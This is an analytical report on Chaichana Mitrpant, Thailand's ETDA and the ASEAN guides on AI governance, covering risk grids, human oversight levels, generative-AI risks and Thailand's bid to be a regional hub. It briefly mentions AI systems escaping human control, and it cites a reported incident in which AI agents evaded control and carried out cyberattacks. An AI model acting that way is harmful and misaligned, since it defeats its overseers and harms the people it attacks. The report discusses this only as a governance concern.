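# Chaichana Mitrpant on ASEAN regional AI governance and Thailand's place in it

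## Chaichana Mitrpant, his agency and the ASEAN guides on AI

Chaichana Mitrpant is the executive director of Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), the government body that writes the country's guidance on AI governance and would enforce its draft AI law. Thailand belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose member governments have agreed two sets of voluntary guidance on AI, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (February 2024) and an expanded guide on generative AI (2025). ASEAN has no AI regulator of its own, so it is up to national bodies such as ETDA to put the guidance into practice. Few of Chaichana's remarks on the region are on record, and none found so far deals with the ASEAN Guide itself. The guides reflect what the member governments could agree on and are not evidence of his own views.

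### From ThaiCERT to the head of ETDA

Chaichana (Thais go by their given names) is an electrical engineer with degrees from Rice University and the University of Michigan and a doctorate from the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. RSA Conference's *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant*, a speaker biography from his years as ETDA's deputy executive director, describes him as head of the agency's digital forensics work and of ThaiCERT, the Thailand Computer Emergency Response Team. ThaiCERT is the official point of contact for computer security incidents on the Thai internet, according to FST Media's *Dr. Soranun Jiwasurat*, a profile of another ETDA deputy. Chaichana also supervised a policy research team and sat on sub-committees that helped make Thailand's rules on electronic transactions. A later biography, GFTN's *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant* (2025), credits him with launching the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity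 Capacity Building Centre, which trains cybersecurity staff from ASEAN member states.

The GFTN biography also contains the phrase that most often sums up his approach at ETDA, "Co-Creation Regulator". It means a regulator that works with the companies and agencies in its field to develop the digital economy, rather than simply handing down rules. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the phrase is better evidence of how he and his agency want to present their work than of how they behave.

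ETDA sits under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. Its main work covers standards for electronic transactions, digital identity, oversight of digital platform services, and "trust services" such as electronic signatures. AI is a newer part of its work. The agency has run an AI Governance Center since 2022, and GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports Chaichana's announcement that the center will become an AI Governance Practice Center. The draft Thai law would give ETDA new powers to order a company to correct an AI system, suspend a service or block a system outright, according to Tech for Good Institute's *Governance Meets Reality* (2026).

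### How ASEAN agrees on guidance

ASEAN's member governments decide by consensus, so a text goes forward only when none of them objects. ASEAN had ten members when the ASEAN Guide came out and eleven by January 2026, according to *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The digital ministers, who meet once a year, make the decisions on digital policy. They endorsed the Guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024. Singapore's minister chaired that meeting and Thailand's digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, was vice-chair, according to the joint statement (ASEAN, 2024). Senior officials below the ministers coordinate AI matters, with support from a Working Group on AI Governance.

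ASEAN decides by consensus and its members have very different resources, which favours texts that each state can apply in its own way. The ministers' joint statement from Hanoi in January 2026 described the recommendations from a regional dialogue with industry as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each state would select what suited its priorities, institutions and level of technology (ASEAN, 2026). The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024), a consultancy's summary, attributes the 2024 Guide's flexible approach to the members' different stages of digital development. US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* gives the same reason and praises the light touch as pragmatic. The Council speaks for American companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules, so its praise carries less weight than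 the explanation it shares with the consultancy.

The terms "voluntary guidance" and "interoperability" recur in the rest of this report. Voluntary guidance, which lawyers also call soft law, is published rules of good practice that carry no legal penalty. A Thai company that ignores the ASEAN Guide faces no fine for it, but the same conduct may still breach Thailand's data protection law, because the guidance leaves every national law in force. Different countries' rules are interoperable when work done to comply with one country's rules counts towards complying with another's. For example, a company that had tested a credit-scoring system for bias and documented the results for one government could show the same file to the next.

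### The ASEAN Guide and its principles

The Guide grew out of ASEAN's digital masterplan for 2021 to 2025, which called for regional guidance on best practice in AI governance and ethics. The drafters consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, but Singapore had the strongest influence. The OECD policy database entry *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2025) lists Singapore's digital ministry, then called the Ministry of Communications and Information, as the responsible organisation. The risk questionnaire in the annex is adapted from one by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission.

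The ASEAN Guide is mainly for organisations. It divides them into developers, who design or produce AI systems, and deployers, who use them, whether they built or bought them. Most of the duties fall on deployers. A bank that buys a scoring system from a software company is the deployer and should answer for the system's decisions. The Guide suggests that such a buyer use its contract to require the developer to provide information about the data, the development process and the safeguards in the model. Only the two chapters of national and regional recommendations address governments directly, although the Guide also encourages public authorities to consult the whole document when they make policy.

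The Guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that recommend, filter or predict, as opposed to generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. It applies to commercial and non-military or dual-use applications, wording that could be read as either including or excluding technology with both civilian and military uses. The Guide also does not keep strictly to traditional AI, as several of its worked examples come from the Singapore government's own projects with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

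Seven principles open the document:

- Transparency and explainability. Deployers should tell people when an AI system is in use, what data it draws on and what part it plays in a decision, and should be able to give reasons for its outputs. Where a model is too opaque for that, the drafters accept substitutes such as an audit trail or proof that the system gives the same result under the same conditions.
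- Fairness and equity. Deployers should test regularly for bias and correct what they find. The training data for a system used in schools, for instance, should include students of different genders and ethnicities.
- Security and safety. Systems should withstand attacks such as the deliberate corruption of training data, and a person should be able to step in before an unsafe decision does harm.
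- Human-centricity. This principle rules out manipulative design, such as default settings that share a user's data against the user's interest. It extends to employment: deployers should assess how a system will affect jobs before they introduce it at scale.
- Privacy and data governance. Organisations should follow the data protection law of each country and collect no more data than they need.
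- Accountability and integrity. People answer for what a system does, and they should at least document and correct its errors.
- Robustness and reliability. A system should perform consistently and cope with unexpected inputs, which calls for rigorous testing before release.

### Four components, from the boardroom to the customer

The principles are general enough to suit almost any government. The practical content is in the four components of the ASEAN framework, which cover internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

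Internal governance means deciding who inside an organisation is responsible. The drafters propose a central multidisciplinary body, such as an ethics board, and a route for passing difficult cases up to it. They concede that this may be too much for a small company, which can concentrate on its main risks instead. The Singapore government uses a light structure for its language-model products. Teams can experiment internally without permission, but they need approval from a central working group before testing a product with outside users and again before full release.

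Operations management covers five stages: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, building the model, analysing the outcome, and deployment with monitoring. Much of the detail concerns bias. Developers should, within reason, avoid letting characteristics such as gender or ethnicity drive a system's decisions, but the guide encourages them to use these characteristics when checking the results, because otherwise they could not see whether one group fares worse. Monitoring continues after launch because the data a system processes in use can drift from its training data. One of the cases is UCARE.AI, whose software predicts patients' bills in four Singapore hospitals with 82% accuracy. Business staff at each hospital tried the predictions before launch, and the company continued to retrain the model afterwards.

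Communication with stakeholders covers customers and employees. A company should tell chatbot users that no human is answering. People should have a way to complain, and the drafters consider it reasonable to offer human review when a fully automated decision may significantly affect someone. Whether users may opt out altogether depends on the degree of risk, whether the decision is reversible, and the cost of running a second system in parallel.

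### Setting the level of human involvement

The remaining component is the part of the ASEAN Guide most like a procedure. A deployer first states what the system is for, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and checks that aim against the seven principles. The deployer then estimates how severe the possible harm is, how many people it could reach and how likely it is, and places the system on a grid of probability against severity. The ASEAN Guide gives no formula, because the meaning of harm varies by sector. It instead lists factors to consider, including people's lives and livelihoods, their privacy, the integrity of markets, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

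The position on the grid points to one of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system only gives recommendations, and a person makes every decision. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can take over, as the driver of a partly self-driving car must. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone and nobody can override it.

The severity and probability of harm from a product recommender on a shopping website are both low, because an irrelevant suggestion does almost no damage and the shopper can ignore it. The recommender can therefore run with the human out of the loop, but for transparency the website should still tell shoppers that it uses their purchase history to choose what they see. The risk can also depend on the number of users. If many investors rely on the same AI tool for stock tips, they may all buy and sell together and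 make the market more volatile.

A system that helps diagnose patients is at the other end. A mistake can kill a patient, and nobody can reverse it. Here the human stays in the loop, so the software offers a prediction, but a doctor makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. This is a safeguard only if the doctor understands the prediction, so a tool that estimates the likelihood of cardiac arrest should show which factors, such as age or blood pressure, most affected the estimate. The drafters also warn of automation bias, in which a doctor who has often seen the software be right may begin to approve its output by habit and miss the occasional error.

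The method is less exact than the grid suggests. A system is minimal risk if severity and probability are both low, and high risk if either or both are high. Taken literally, those definitions fill all four cells of the grid and leave none for the medium level that the Guide also describes, so a deployer must draw its own finer scale. The Guide also counts damage to the integrity of markets as a sign of severe harm, yet it names high-speed trading as a case where keeping a human in the loop is unfeasible. Some systems may thus need close human control that is not feasible in practice. The Guide leaves that judgment to the deployer, which has a commercial interest in running the system, and provides for no outside body to check it.

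### What the Guide recommends to governments

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics recommends that national governments train workers and students, support AI start-ups, invest in research, raise public awareness, and encourage businesses to adopt tools for putting the Guide into practice, such as AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore. Governments could, for example, release selected public data for companies to use, pay part of the fees for courses in AI ethics, or open "sandboxes" in which researchers try out products under official supervision. None of the five recommendations involves passing an AI law or appointing a regulator.

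The Guide makes three recommendations for the region: a working group on AI governance with representatives of each member state, an adaptation of the Guide to cover generative AI, and a compendium of cases in which organisations have applied the Guide. According to The Asia Group's summary, the ministers' declaration from their Singapore meeting established the working group along with the Guide. The working group's suggested tasks include building regional tools for AI governance and proposing updates as the technology changes. By January 2026, according to ASEAN, it had also become the contact point on AI for foreign governments and industry. The adaptation to generative AI came out in 2025, and Crowell & Moring credit the working group with publishing it.

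### The Expanded Guide on generative AI

The Expanded ASEAN Guide supplements the 2024 guide, whose definitions and recommendations still apply. It repeats six risks of generative AI from the earlier guide: plausible mistakes that readers take for human judgment, false information, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private or confidential data, and the repetition of biases from the training material. It also adds "frontier" risks, which concern far more advanced systems. Malicious users might get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, people might lose control of autonomous systems, and such systems might pursue goals that harm human interests. The Expanded Guide, written in 2025, says that AI at the time could not yet escape human control, and it leaves these risks for future consideration. It treats the effects of AI on jobs, energy use and the climate as long-term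 systemic risks.

Recommendations follow in nine policy areas, each with proposals for ASEAN to explore.

| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Bring developers, cloud providers, deployers and regulators together to agree who is responsible for what |
| Data | Promote shared datasets in the region's languages and a common approach to personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree on what developers should disclose to deployers |
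| Incident reporting | Settle what counts as an AI incident and how organisations should record and report one |
| Testing and assurance | Develop benchmarks that reflect local languages and cultures, and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Encourage rewards for finding vulnerabilities, share knowledge of attacks, and write guidelines on secure design |
| Content provenance | Share methods for showing where a piece of content came from |
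| Safety and alignment research | Convene researchers and link national AI safety institutes |
| AI for public good | Collect examples of responsible use and run public education |

Interoperability comes up in most of these areas. The drafters repeatedly advise ASEAN to stay close to the work of the International Organization for Standardization, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the OECD, so that companies do not face different rules in Southeast Asia than elsewhere. They also want interoperability within the region. A shared list of testing tools, for example, would make companies more certain of a test's value.

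Content provenance means establishing who or what made an image, a recording or a text. One method is a digital watermark, a signal embedded in the content. Another is to attach cryptographic data to the file to record its origin. The Expanded Guide acknowledges that people can alter some watermarks and strip out identifying data, and concludes that technical methods need policies and enforcement behind them. National governments are responsible for enforcement, but the guide makes no recommendations to national policymakers. It proposes only regional measures, in which ASEAN would encourage members to share their experience and keep a repository of real examples.

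Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The ASEAN drafters observe that experts still disagree about how to guarantee a system's behaviour, and they propose forums where researchers and national institutes can compare findings and avoid duplicating work. ASEAN leaders then adopted a declaration in 2025 to establish an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which is meant to complement the working group. Malaysia's digital minister announced that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Crowell & Moring.

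The Expanded Guide addresses companies mainly in its opening chapter, which restates the seven principles for generative AI. It advises developers and deployers to check for bias at every stage from training data to output, prepare for data breaches, and set measurable limits for acceptable results, since a generative system will not give the same answer every time. The guide lets companies weigh openness about training data against the protection of trade secrets. The guidance is not binding on companies, and member states apply the policy recommendations voluntarily.

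## His case for shared principles that each country adapts

Chaichana's fullest known statement on why AI governance should vary comes from his keynote on 29 June 2026 at AI Governance Week, a five-day conference that ETDA held in Bangkok. He compared AI governance to Thai massage, which has to suit each person. He argued that organisations, industries and countries face different risks from AI, so no single framework can serve them all. He also said the challenge now was to turn ethical principles into governance that works in practice across different sectors, rather than to develop the principles. GovInsider paraphrased these passages rather than quoting them, so the wording may be the reporter's.

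In one of his examples, a student used generative AI to manipulate a classmate's image and then circulated it. ETDA responded with a pilot programme that trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics, and it simplified its guidelines on generative AI for them. It also developed a playbook for schools based on UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a procedure for identifying whom an AI system could affect and how. Teachers, parents and students helped to identify the risks. This is a convincing example of adaptation because it combined an existing method with the knowledge of people familiar with the school.

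His view that practice is now the harder part has some support. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) reports that about 88% of organisations worldwide are adopting AI but only 8% of those have a complete governance framework, though it gives no source for the figures. The point was also the theme of the whole conference. IRCAI (2026), a participating AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, described the discussions in much the same terms without mentioning Chaichana.

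Twelve days before the keynote, he had described what should stay the same everywhere. In ETDA's announcement of the event, published on Thailand4 as *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026), he called governance essential to building trust as AI increasingly shapes decisions, public services and critical systems. He said the goal was "not to constrain innovation" but to have it develop safely, responsibly and in line with international standards. Together, the two statements imply that local rules can differ as long as they stay within those standards. He did not name the standards, and how much local rules can differ depends on which ones he meant. Governments can follow UNESCO's principles on AI ethics in very different ways, while a technical standard that an auditor can check leaves them much less room.

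The claim about innovation depends on trust. The digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, argued when he opened the conference that people will use AI systems if they trust them. That is plausible for a bank or a hospital, which needs the public's confidence, but less clear for a start-up that has to pay for tests and paperwork before it has any customers. Thailand's Office of the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, was more cautious at the conference, saying that the law must protect people without burdening innovation more than necessary. Its remark appears in ETDA's unsigned account of the week, which the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) republished.

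### From a Thai clinic to a regional center

Chaichana's earlier remarks were about Thailand alone. When ETDA launched its AI Governance Clinic on 8 November 2022, he described it as the beginning of cooperation between agencies "to promote AI governance in the country", according to NECTEC (2022), the national electronics and computer research center and a project partner. The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector* (2022) reports that he expected the clinic to make Thailand more competitive and add value to its digital economy. Thailand was mainly learning from others at the time, and the clinic was to collect expertise from leading countries, starting with healthcare. In a 2021 index of governments' readiness for AI, Thailand ranked 59th of 160 countries, with a below-average score for governance and ethics.

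The idea of adapting international rules belongs to ETDA at least as much as to its director. In 2022 Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at the agency, said that the clinic would develop a framework in line with both Thailand's context and international standards. Four years later Post Today described the center's mission in almost the same words.

In the spring of 2024, after the European Parliament had approved the EU AI Act, Chaichana was still looking abroad for models. He cited a joint study with Thammasat University of AI regulation in Europe and Brazil, and said that both had managed to prohibit high-risk AI while encouraging development with incentives and sandboxes. The Thaiger's *Thailand gears up for stricter AI regulations, eyeing legal framework* reported his remarks, relying on the Bangkok Post. The EU law bans a short list of practices and permits high-risk systems under conditions,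 so the description of it is loose, though the reporters may be responsible for that.

The regional ambition came from the government. In June 2025 Paetongtarn Shinawatra, then prime minister, announced the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC) at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok as part of a plan to make Thailand a regional hub for ethical AI, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). A year later the title of Chaichana's keynote included "Regional Hub", according to ETDA's opening-day release (2026). In 2022 he had been gathering foreign knowledge for Thai agencies and drawing up a governance framework. By 2026 he was offering Thai tools to neighbouring countries and getting organisations to use one.

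In his latest remarks, from August 2026, he returned to Thailand's own digital services. He called ETDA a "Co-Creation Regulator & Facilitator", a longer form of the label in his biography, and said that besides issuing rules it builds mechanisms that make online transactions easier and more trustworthy, according to Spring News (2026). He showed the same preference for practice over documents in the keynote.

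### The argument and how well it holds

The case for shared principles and local rules has three steps:

1. Countries differ in their laws, institutions and risks, so a rule that works in one may fail in another.
2. AI services cross borders, so no country can govern them alone.
3. Governments should therefore agree on principles, and each should decide how to apply them at home.

Chaichana made the first point in his keynote, at least about risks. The point about borders comes from ETDA's account of the week, and the conclusion combines his keynote with his statement on international standards. Searches of Thai and English sources found no remark by him on the ASEAN Guide or on voluntary regional rules. His agency's position suggests that he would apply the argument to ASEAN's guidance, but this is an inference. The argument does not imply that he opposes binding rules, since he also said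 that ETDA's guidelines would become mandatory for Thai state agencies once approved.

Data rules do differ across ASEAN. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* identifies data flow rules as a bottleneck in Brunei, Indonesia and Vietnam, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar lack data regulation. A regional rule that relied on national data protection laws would have little basis in those last three countries. But the OECD treats much of this variation as a problem. It also lists restrictions on telecommunications and computer services, and barriers to foreign AI specialists. Governments created these restrictions and could lift them, so they are a poor reason for permanently different AI rules.

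Chaichana's keynote also grouped organisations, industries and countries together, but risks often differ more between industries than between countries. A hospital in Bangkok that uses software to read X-rays has more in common with a hospital in Hanoi than with an online shop in Bangkok. A single regional law could handle that by setting stricter duties for medical systems than for shopping systems. The massage comparison is a good argument for tailoring rules to each use, but it does not show that each country needs its own rules. The argument for national rules has to rest on differences in courts, regulators, languages and existing laws.

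Some of that evidence comes from Thailand. Participants at a Bangkok roundtable in May 2024 linked fears of overregulation to the earlier debate over Thailand's adoption of European-style data protection rules, and called for AI rules suited to Thailand, according to AI Singapore (2026), a research programme whose governance team organised the event. On 2 May 2025, ETDA explained that its earlier drafts of an AI law had followed the EU's framework and needed reworking to suit local conditions. ETDA had therefore tried something close to copying before its officials argued against it. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), a law firm's note on the May 2025 session, adds that the drafting had paused for two years.

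In the second step, by contrast, ETDA argues that models, data, services and their effects all cross borders, so trust has to rest on principles that many countries accept. A Thai company may well use a model that an American firm trained and runs from servers in a third country. Thai guidance can cover when the company should keep a human in the loop, but it has little influence on how the American firm builds the model. Post Today mentions an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped control and carried out cyberattacks. A Thai user of OpenAI's products could not have prevented it, however careful they were.

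Jam Kraprayoon, a senior researcher at the US think tank IAPS, argues in BIIA's *Southeast Asia's AI edge lies in reading diverse risks and collective influence* that for risks of this kind, countries need joint influence over developers more than local versions of the rules. He says ASEAN is more likely to influence AI governance if it bargains collectively, because it can then offer access to a large shared market. Governments that share only principles would find this hard, since collective bargaining requires them to agree on specific demands.

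### What adaptation leaves in common

The conclusion depends on how much stays the same after each country adapts the rules. At a minimum, the principles stay the same. All 194 UNESCO member states have endorsed the organization's recommendation on AI ethics, according to The Nation, so they already agree on principles. Governments still have to decide what fairness or transparency requires of, for example, a bank.

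A shared method would do more to help countries understand each other's assessments. ETDA has turned UNESCO's impact assessment into a Thai playbook that guides an organisation through setting the system's aim, identifying the people it affects, assessing the risks, putting safeguards in place before use, naming who is responsible, and monitoring the results afterwards. Another country that adapted the same UNESCO procedure could follow a Thai company's assessment fairly easily, even if its own list of risks was different.

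Without a shared method, a company may have to do the same work twice. If Thailand and Vietnam each rewrite the bias test for credit-scoring systems to suit local conditions, a lender that operates in both countries has to run two tests, even though both countries share the principle of fairness. Two tests may be justified, since the groups at risk of discrimination differ between the countries, but most of the extra work falls on companies that operate across the region.

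ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* (2025), a policy brief from a research institute that advises the region's governments, names policy fragmentation and uneven adoption of AI among the barriers to inclusive growth in ASEAN. Contrary to ETDA's conclusion, Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) calls for binding ASEAN rules to close the gap.

Thailand's draft AI law keeps a risk-based framework inspired by the EU AI Act but adapts it by relying heavily on each sector's existing regulators, according to MLex's *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*. A European company would recognise the principle that riskier systems carry heavier duties, but would have to deal with different authorities.

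Neither the keynote, as reported, nor the June statement sets out what a country may not change. Without such a limit, a government could drop a safeguard it found inconvenient, such as the right to complain about an automated decision, and call the change adaptation. Chaichana comes closest to setting a limit when he refers to international standards, but how firm that limit is depends on the standards he has in mind.

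### Lamlert, ETDA and the minister on the region

Three statements from the same summer apply the idea to the region more directly than Chaichana did. Rojana Lamlert heads the AI Governance Center under him. A week before the keynote, ETDA reported her as saying that the new center would help countries in the region adapt AI governance to their own circumstances rather than model it on one particular country. The release, *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (Thailand4, 2026), cites differences in legal frameworks, infrastructure, technological capabilities and risks. It paraphrases her on this point and quotes her directly only on the center's role as a hub. It also rejects a "one-size-fits-all formula", the same expression GovInsider used in reporting the keynote, which suggests a common message within the agency.

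ETDA made this case most strongly in its account of 21 July. It argued that the region does not need a single AI law, because countries differ in law, technology, language, culture and economy. The region has more need, it said, of a place to learn, exchange experience and develop approaches that connect with one another. ETDA added that Thailand offers itself as common ground and does not set standards for others to follow. It also argued that rules have to change as new evidence comes in, because a law that suits today's technology may miss tomorrow's risks. This argument against a single law is stronger in ASEAN than it would be elsewhere, because any one member could block an amendment. But national laws can stall too, as Thailand's two-year pause shows.

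Governments could reject a single law and still make narrower binding agreements, such as one to accept each other's safety tests. ETDA's position is close to Brookings' account of the region. *AI safety governance the Southeast Asian way* (2025) describes Southeast Asia's approach as a mix of localised regulation and regional coordination, and suggests that other parts of the world could learn from it.

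Chaichanok stressed the importance of preventing fragmentation through international cooperation and interoperable approaches at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026, according to the summary of his speech by Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Thailand's statement at the High-level Governmental Plenary* (2026). He also offered Thailand as a real-world "AI Governance Sandbox", where governments, companies, academics and civil society could test governance frameworks together. Lamlert and ETDA were mainly concerned that countries might copy rules that do not suit them, whereas the minister warned that countries' rules might be incompatible. Both concerns are reasonable, and a common testing ground could address both if the participants agreed on which results they would all accept. The ministry's summary does not mention any such agreement.

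Thailand's wish to be a hub complicates its argument for shared principles that each country adapts. At the opening of AI Governance Week, the minister said that Thailand could help set the direction of AI governance in the region, instead of only receiving guidance from abroad, by developing its own tools and sharing its experience. If neighbouring countries adopt Thai tools unchanged, Thailand becomes the kind of single model that Lamlert advised against, but if they rewrite the tools heavily, a test result from one country may mean little in another.

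## What Thailand has contributed to the regional effort

Thailand has so far contributed to ASEAN's work on AI mainly as a host and chair. It hosted the ministers' meeting at which ASEAN released the Expanded Guide, and it chaired the talks on a digital trade agreement that member states signed in November 2026. The government also presents ETDA's AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC) as a regional hub. The center offers tools and courses, but much of its regional role is still only planned.

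### Thailand's part in the two guides

ASEAN's (2024) joint statement after the Singapore meeting does not record who drafted the ASEAN Guide. It mentions Thailand only as vice-chair of the meeting and host of the next one. Like every member, Thailand had to agree to the Guide, and Thai officials may well have commented on drafts, but Singapore's influence is far easier to trace.

*AI Governance Center* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, goes further and calls Thailand "a key contributor" to the OECD's AI governance initiatives and to ASEAN's AI ethics frameworks. Thailand's national contact point, which supplies information about the country's policies, added the entry on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it the same day. The phrase is therefore probably Thailand's description of itself rather than a finding by the OECD. The entry also describes a UNESCO forum held in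 late June as upcoming, so it was probably written months, or at least weeks, before the OECD published it. It gives no details of Thailand's contribution, which could have been drafting text, joining meetings or hosting one.

Thailand hosted the ASEAN digital ministers' meeting in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025, with Prasert in the chair. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that ASEAN launched the Expanded Guide on the second day. In their joint statement, the ministers welcomed the guide and the establishment of the Working Group on AI Governance (ASEAN, 2025). At their Singapore meeting a year earlier, they had only welcomed a recommendation to set up the group, although some summaries date its establishment to that meeting.

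The chair seems to rotate among members. Thailand was vice-chair in 2024 and chair in 2025, and Vietnam was vice-chair in Bangkok and host in 2026. Thailand therefore did not win the role through its work on AI, and chairing a meeting that welcomes a document is different from writing it. But a chair can help get a text through a body where any member may object.

The ministers also adopted the Bangkok Digital Declaration, which US-ASEAN Business Council (2025) lists as the meeting's concluding document. Its aims include trustworthy AI governance and cooperation against online fraud, according to *Indonesia Backs ASEAN's Digital Vision With Bangkok Declaration at ADGMIN* (Kasan Anuar, 2025). The ministers wanted it to help shape ASEAN's next digital masterplan. The previous masterplan led to the 2024 Guide, so the declaration may matter more for its influence on later ASEAN work than for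 its own requirements.

### From clinic to practice center

ETDA launched its center as a clinic in November 2022, though Tech for Good Institute dates it to 2025. By the time of the OECD entry, the center had written AI governance guidelines, built the AI Readiness Scan, a self-assessment tool for organisations, and opened a sandbox for testing large language models. Its training and knowledge-sharing programmes, including a course for executives, reached more than 20,000 participants in 2024. The entry does not give the number who came from outside Thailand.

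The regional plan became public at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which Thailand hosted in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. It was the first of these forums in the Asia-Pacific, and leaders and experts from 104 countries attended, according to ETDA's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025). On the opening day, Prasert presented the AIGPC to ministers and officials from more than 20 countries. The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025) describes it as a proposal to train people, promote ethical AI technology, and let governments exchange policies.

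ETDA's release, dated the next day, called the same event the center's "official launch". A year later, the agency presented the change again. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long national forum* (2026) announced that AI Governance Week would mark the existing center's transition into the AIGPC, and Tech for Good Institute reports that the center formally took its new name and role that week. Most likely, the government committed to the idea in 2025 and ETDA reorganised its center in 2026. Both announcements concern the same center, so it counts as one Thai contribution.

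Its duties also look more domestic than those in the original proposal. In November 2026 Post Today listed four: developing guidelines and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training staff in public and private organisations, and advising organisations that want to set up AI governance. Any of these could serve a neighbouring country, but the list omits policy exchange between governments, the first of the three purposes listed in 2025.

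Chaichana was part of the Thai delegation when Prasert made the proposal. At the press conference that announced the forum, he had spoken on a panel about UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI, according to The Story Thailand's *Thailand to host first UNESCO AI Ethics Forum in 2025*. As head of ETDA, he is responsible for the center's work, but the prime minister and the digital minister made the offer to other countries.

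Thailand has some experience running a regional center. The ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre, which Chaichana launched, according to his biography, appears in the ministers' joint statements of 2024 and 2025. It has a foreign partner, a defined audience and a place in ASEAN's annual work plans, all of which the AIGPC still needs.

### The bid for UNESCO status

During the forum, Paetongtarn and UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, agreed to designate the AIGPC as a "UNESCO Regional Partner" for carrying out the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics. ETDA said the centre would help countries across Asia and the Pacific, run certification programmes and collect research.

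ETDA is now seeking a more formal position as a UNESCO Category 2 centre. Such a centre works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of the organisation. The host country sets it up and largely pays for it, an agreement with UNESCO defines its tasks, and UNESCO's governing bodies must approve it. In return, the centre may use UNESCO's name and gains access to its networks. IRCAI, a research centre in Slovenia, has this status.

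The main benefit for Thailand would be credibility. A government in the region might accept training more readily from a center with UNESCO's backing than from the agency of a neighbour that wants to lead. The status would not give ETDA authority over other countries or make the center's tools ASEAN standards. Tech for Good Institute gives early 2028 as the target for recognition, while Pattaya Mail says only that the process should continue until then.

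UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) draws on consultations, surveys and interviews with more than 30 institutions and covers law, society, education and science, the economy, and infrastructure. It recognises the national AI strategy and ETDA's guidelines, but concludes that "implementation remains fragmented" and that the capacity to oversee AI is "still nascent". Thai data protection law gives people no right to object to automated decisions. Public bodies don't have to screen AI systems for ethical or human rights problems before buying them, or tell people when they use AI to make a decision. Only 0.5% of civil servants are technical staff. Thai agencies led the research and ETDA contributed to it, so these criticisms come partly from within Thailand.

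The digital minister gave a more positive account a year later. According to ETDA's opening-day release, Chaichanok told AI Governance Week that Thailand ranked 11th in the world for the effectiveness of its AI governance and second for social acceptance of AI. The two accounts can both be right, because a ranking compares Thailand with other countries, many of which have done little, while UNESCO was looking for gaps between Thai practice and its own recommendation.

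Thailand could still teach other countries despite these gaps. Officials in Laos or Cambodia may learn more from ETDA, which recently had to write its first guidelines with few specialists, than from a large regulator in Brussels. But ETDA would need to tell them what went wrong as well as what it achieved.

### What the center can offer its neighbours

The most developed tool is the Thai AI Ethical Impact Assessment Playbook, which ETDA released with 12 toolkits during AI Governance Week. The UNESCO assessment it is based on, published in 2023, first covers the project's purpose, whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve it, who is in charge, and which outsiders should have a say. It then covers safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness.

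Suppose that a welfare office wants software to flag suspicious benefit claims. The playbook's six steps, which ETDA's account on RYT9 lists, might then work like this:

1. The office defines the aim. "Find false claims sooner" is something it can later check, while "modernise the service" is not.
2. It identifies the people affected, including honest claimants whom the software may flag by mistake and the staff who will act on the flags.
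3. It assesses the risks. The software might, for example, flag more people from one province because past inspectors went there more often.
4. It puts safeguards in place before launch, such as a trial on old cases and a rule that an official must review a flag before anyone stops a payment.
5. It names the person responsible, who answers for wrongly stopped payments and can switch the system off.
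6. It monitors the results in use, counts the mistaken flags, and changes or withdraws the software if they fall mainly on one group.

The steps do not depend on Thai law, so another country could use most of them unchanged, though it would need to adapt the third the most. But the procedure relies on the honesty of the organisation that follows it. An office that wants the software can understate the risks, as it can with the ASEAN Guide's risk grid. The Draft Thai AI Act provides for ethical impact assessments, but in a country without such a law the playbook would be voluntary.

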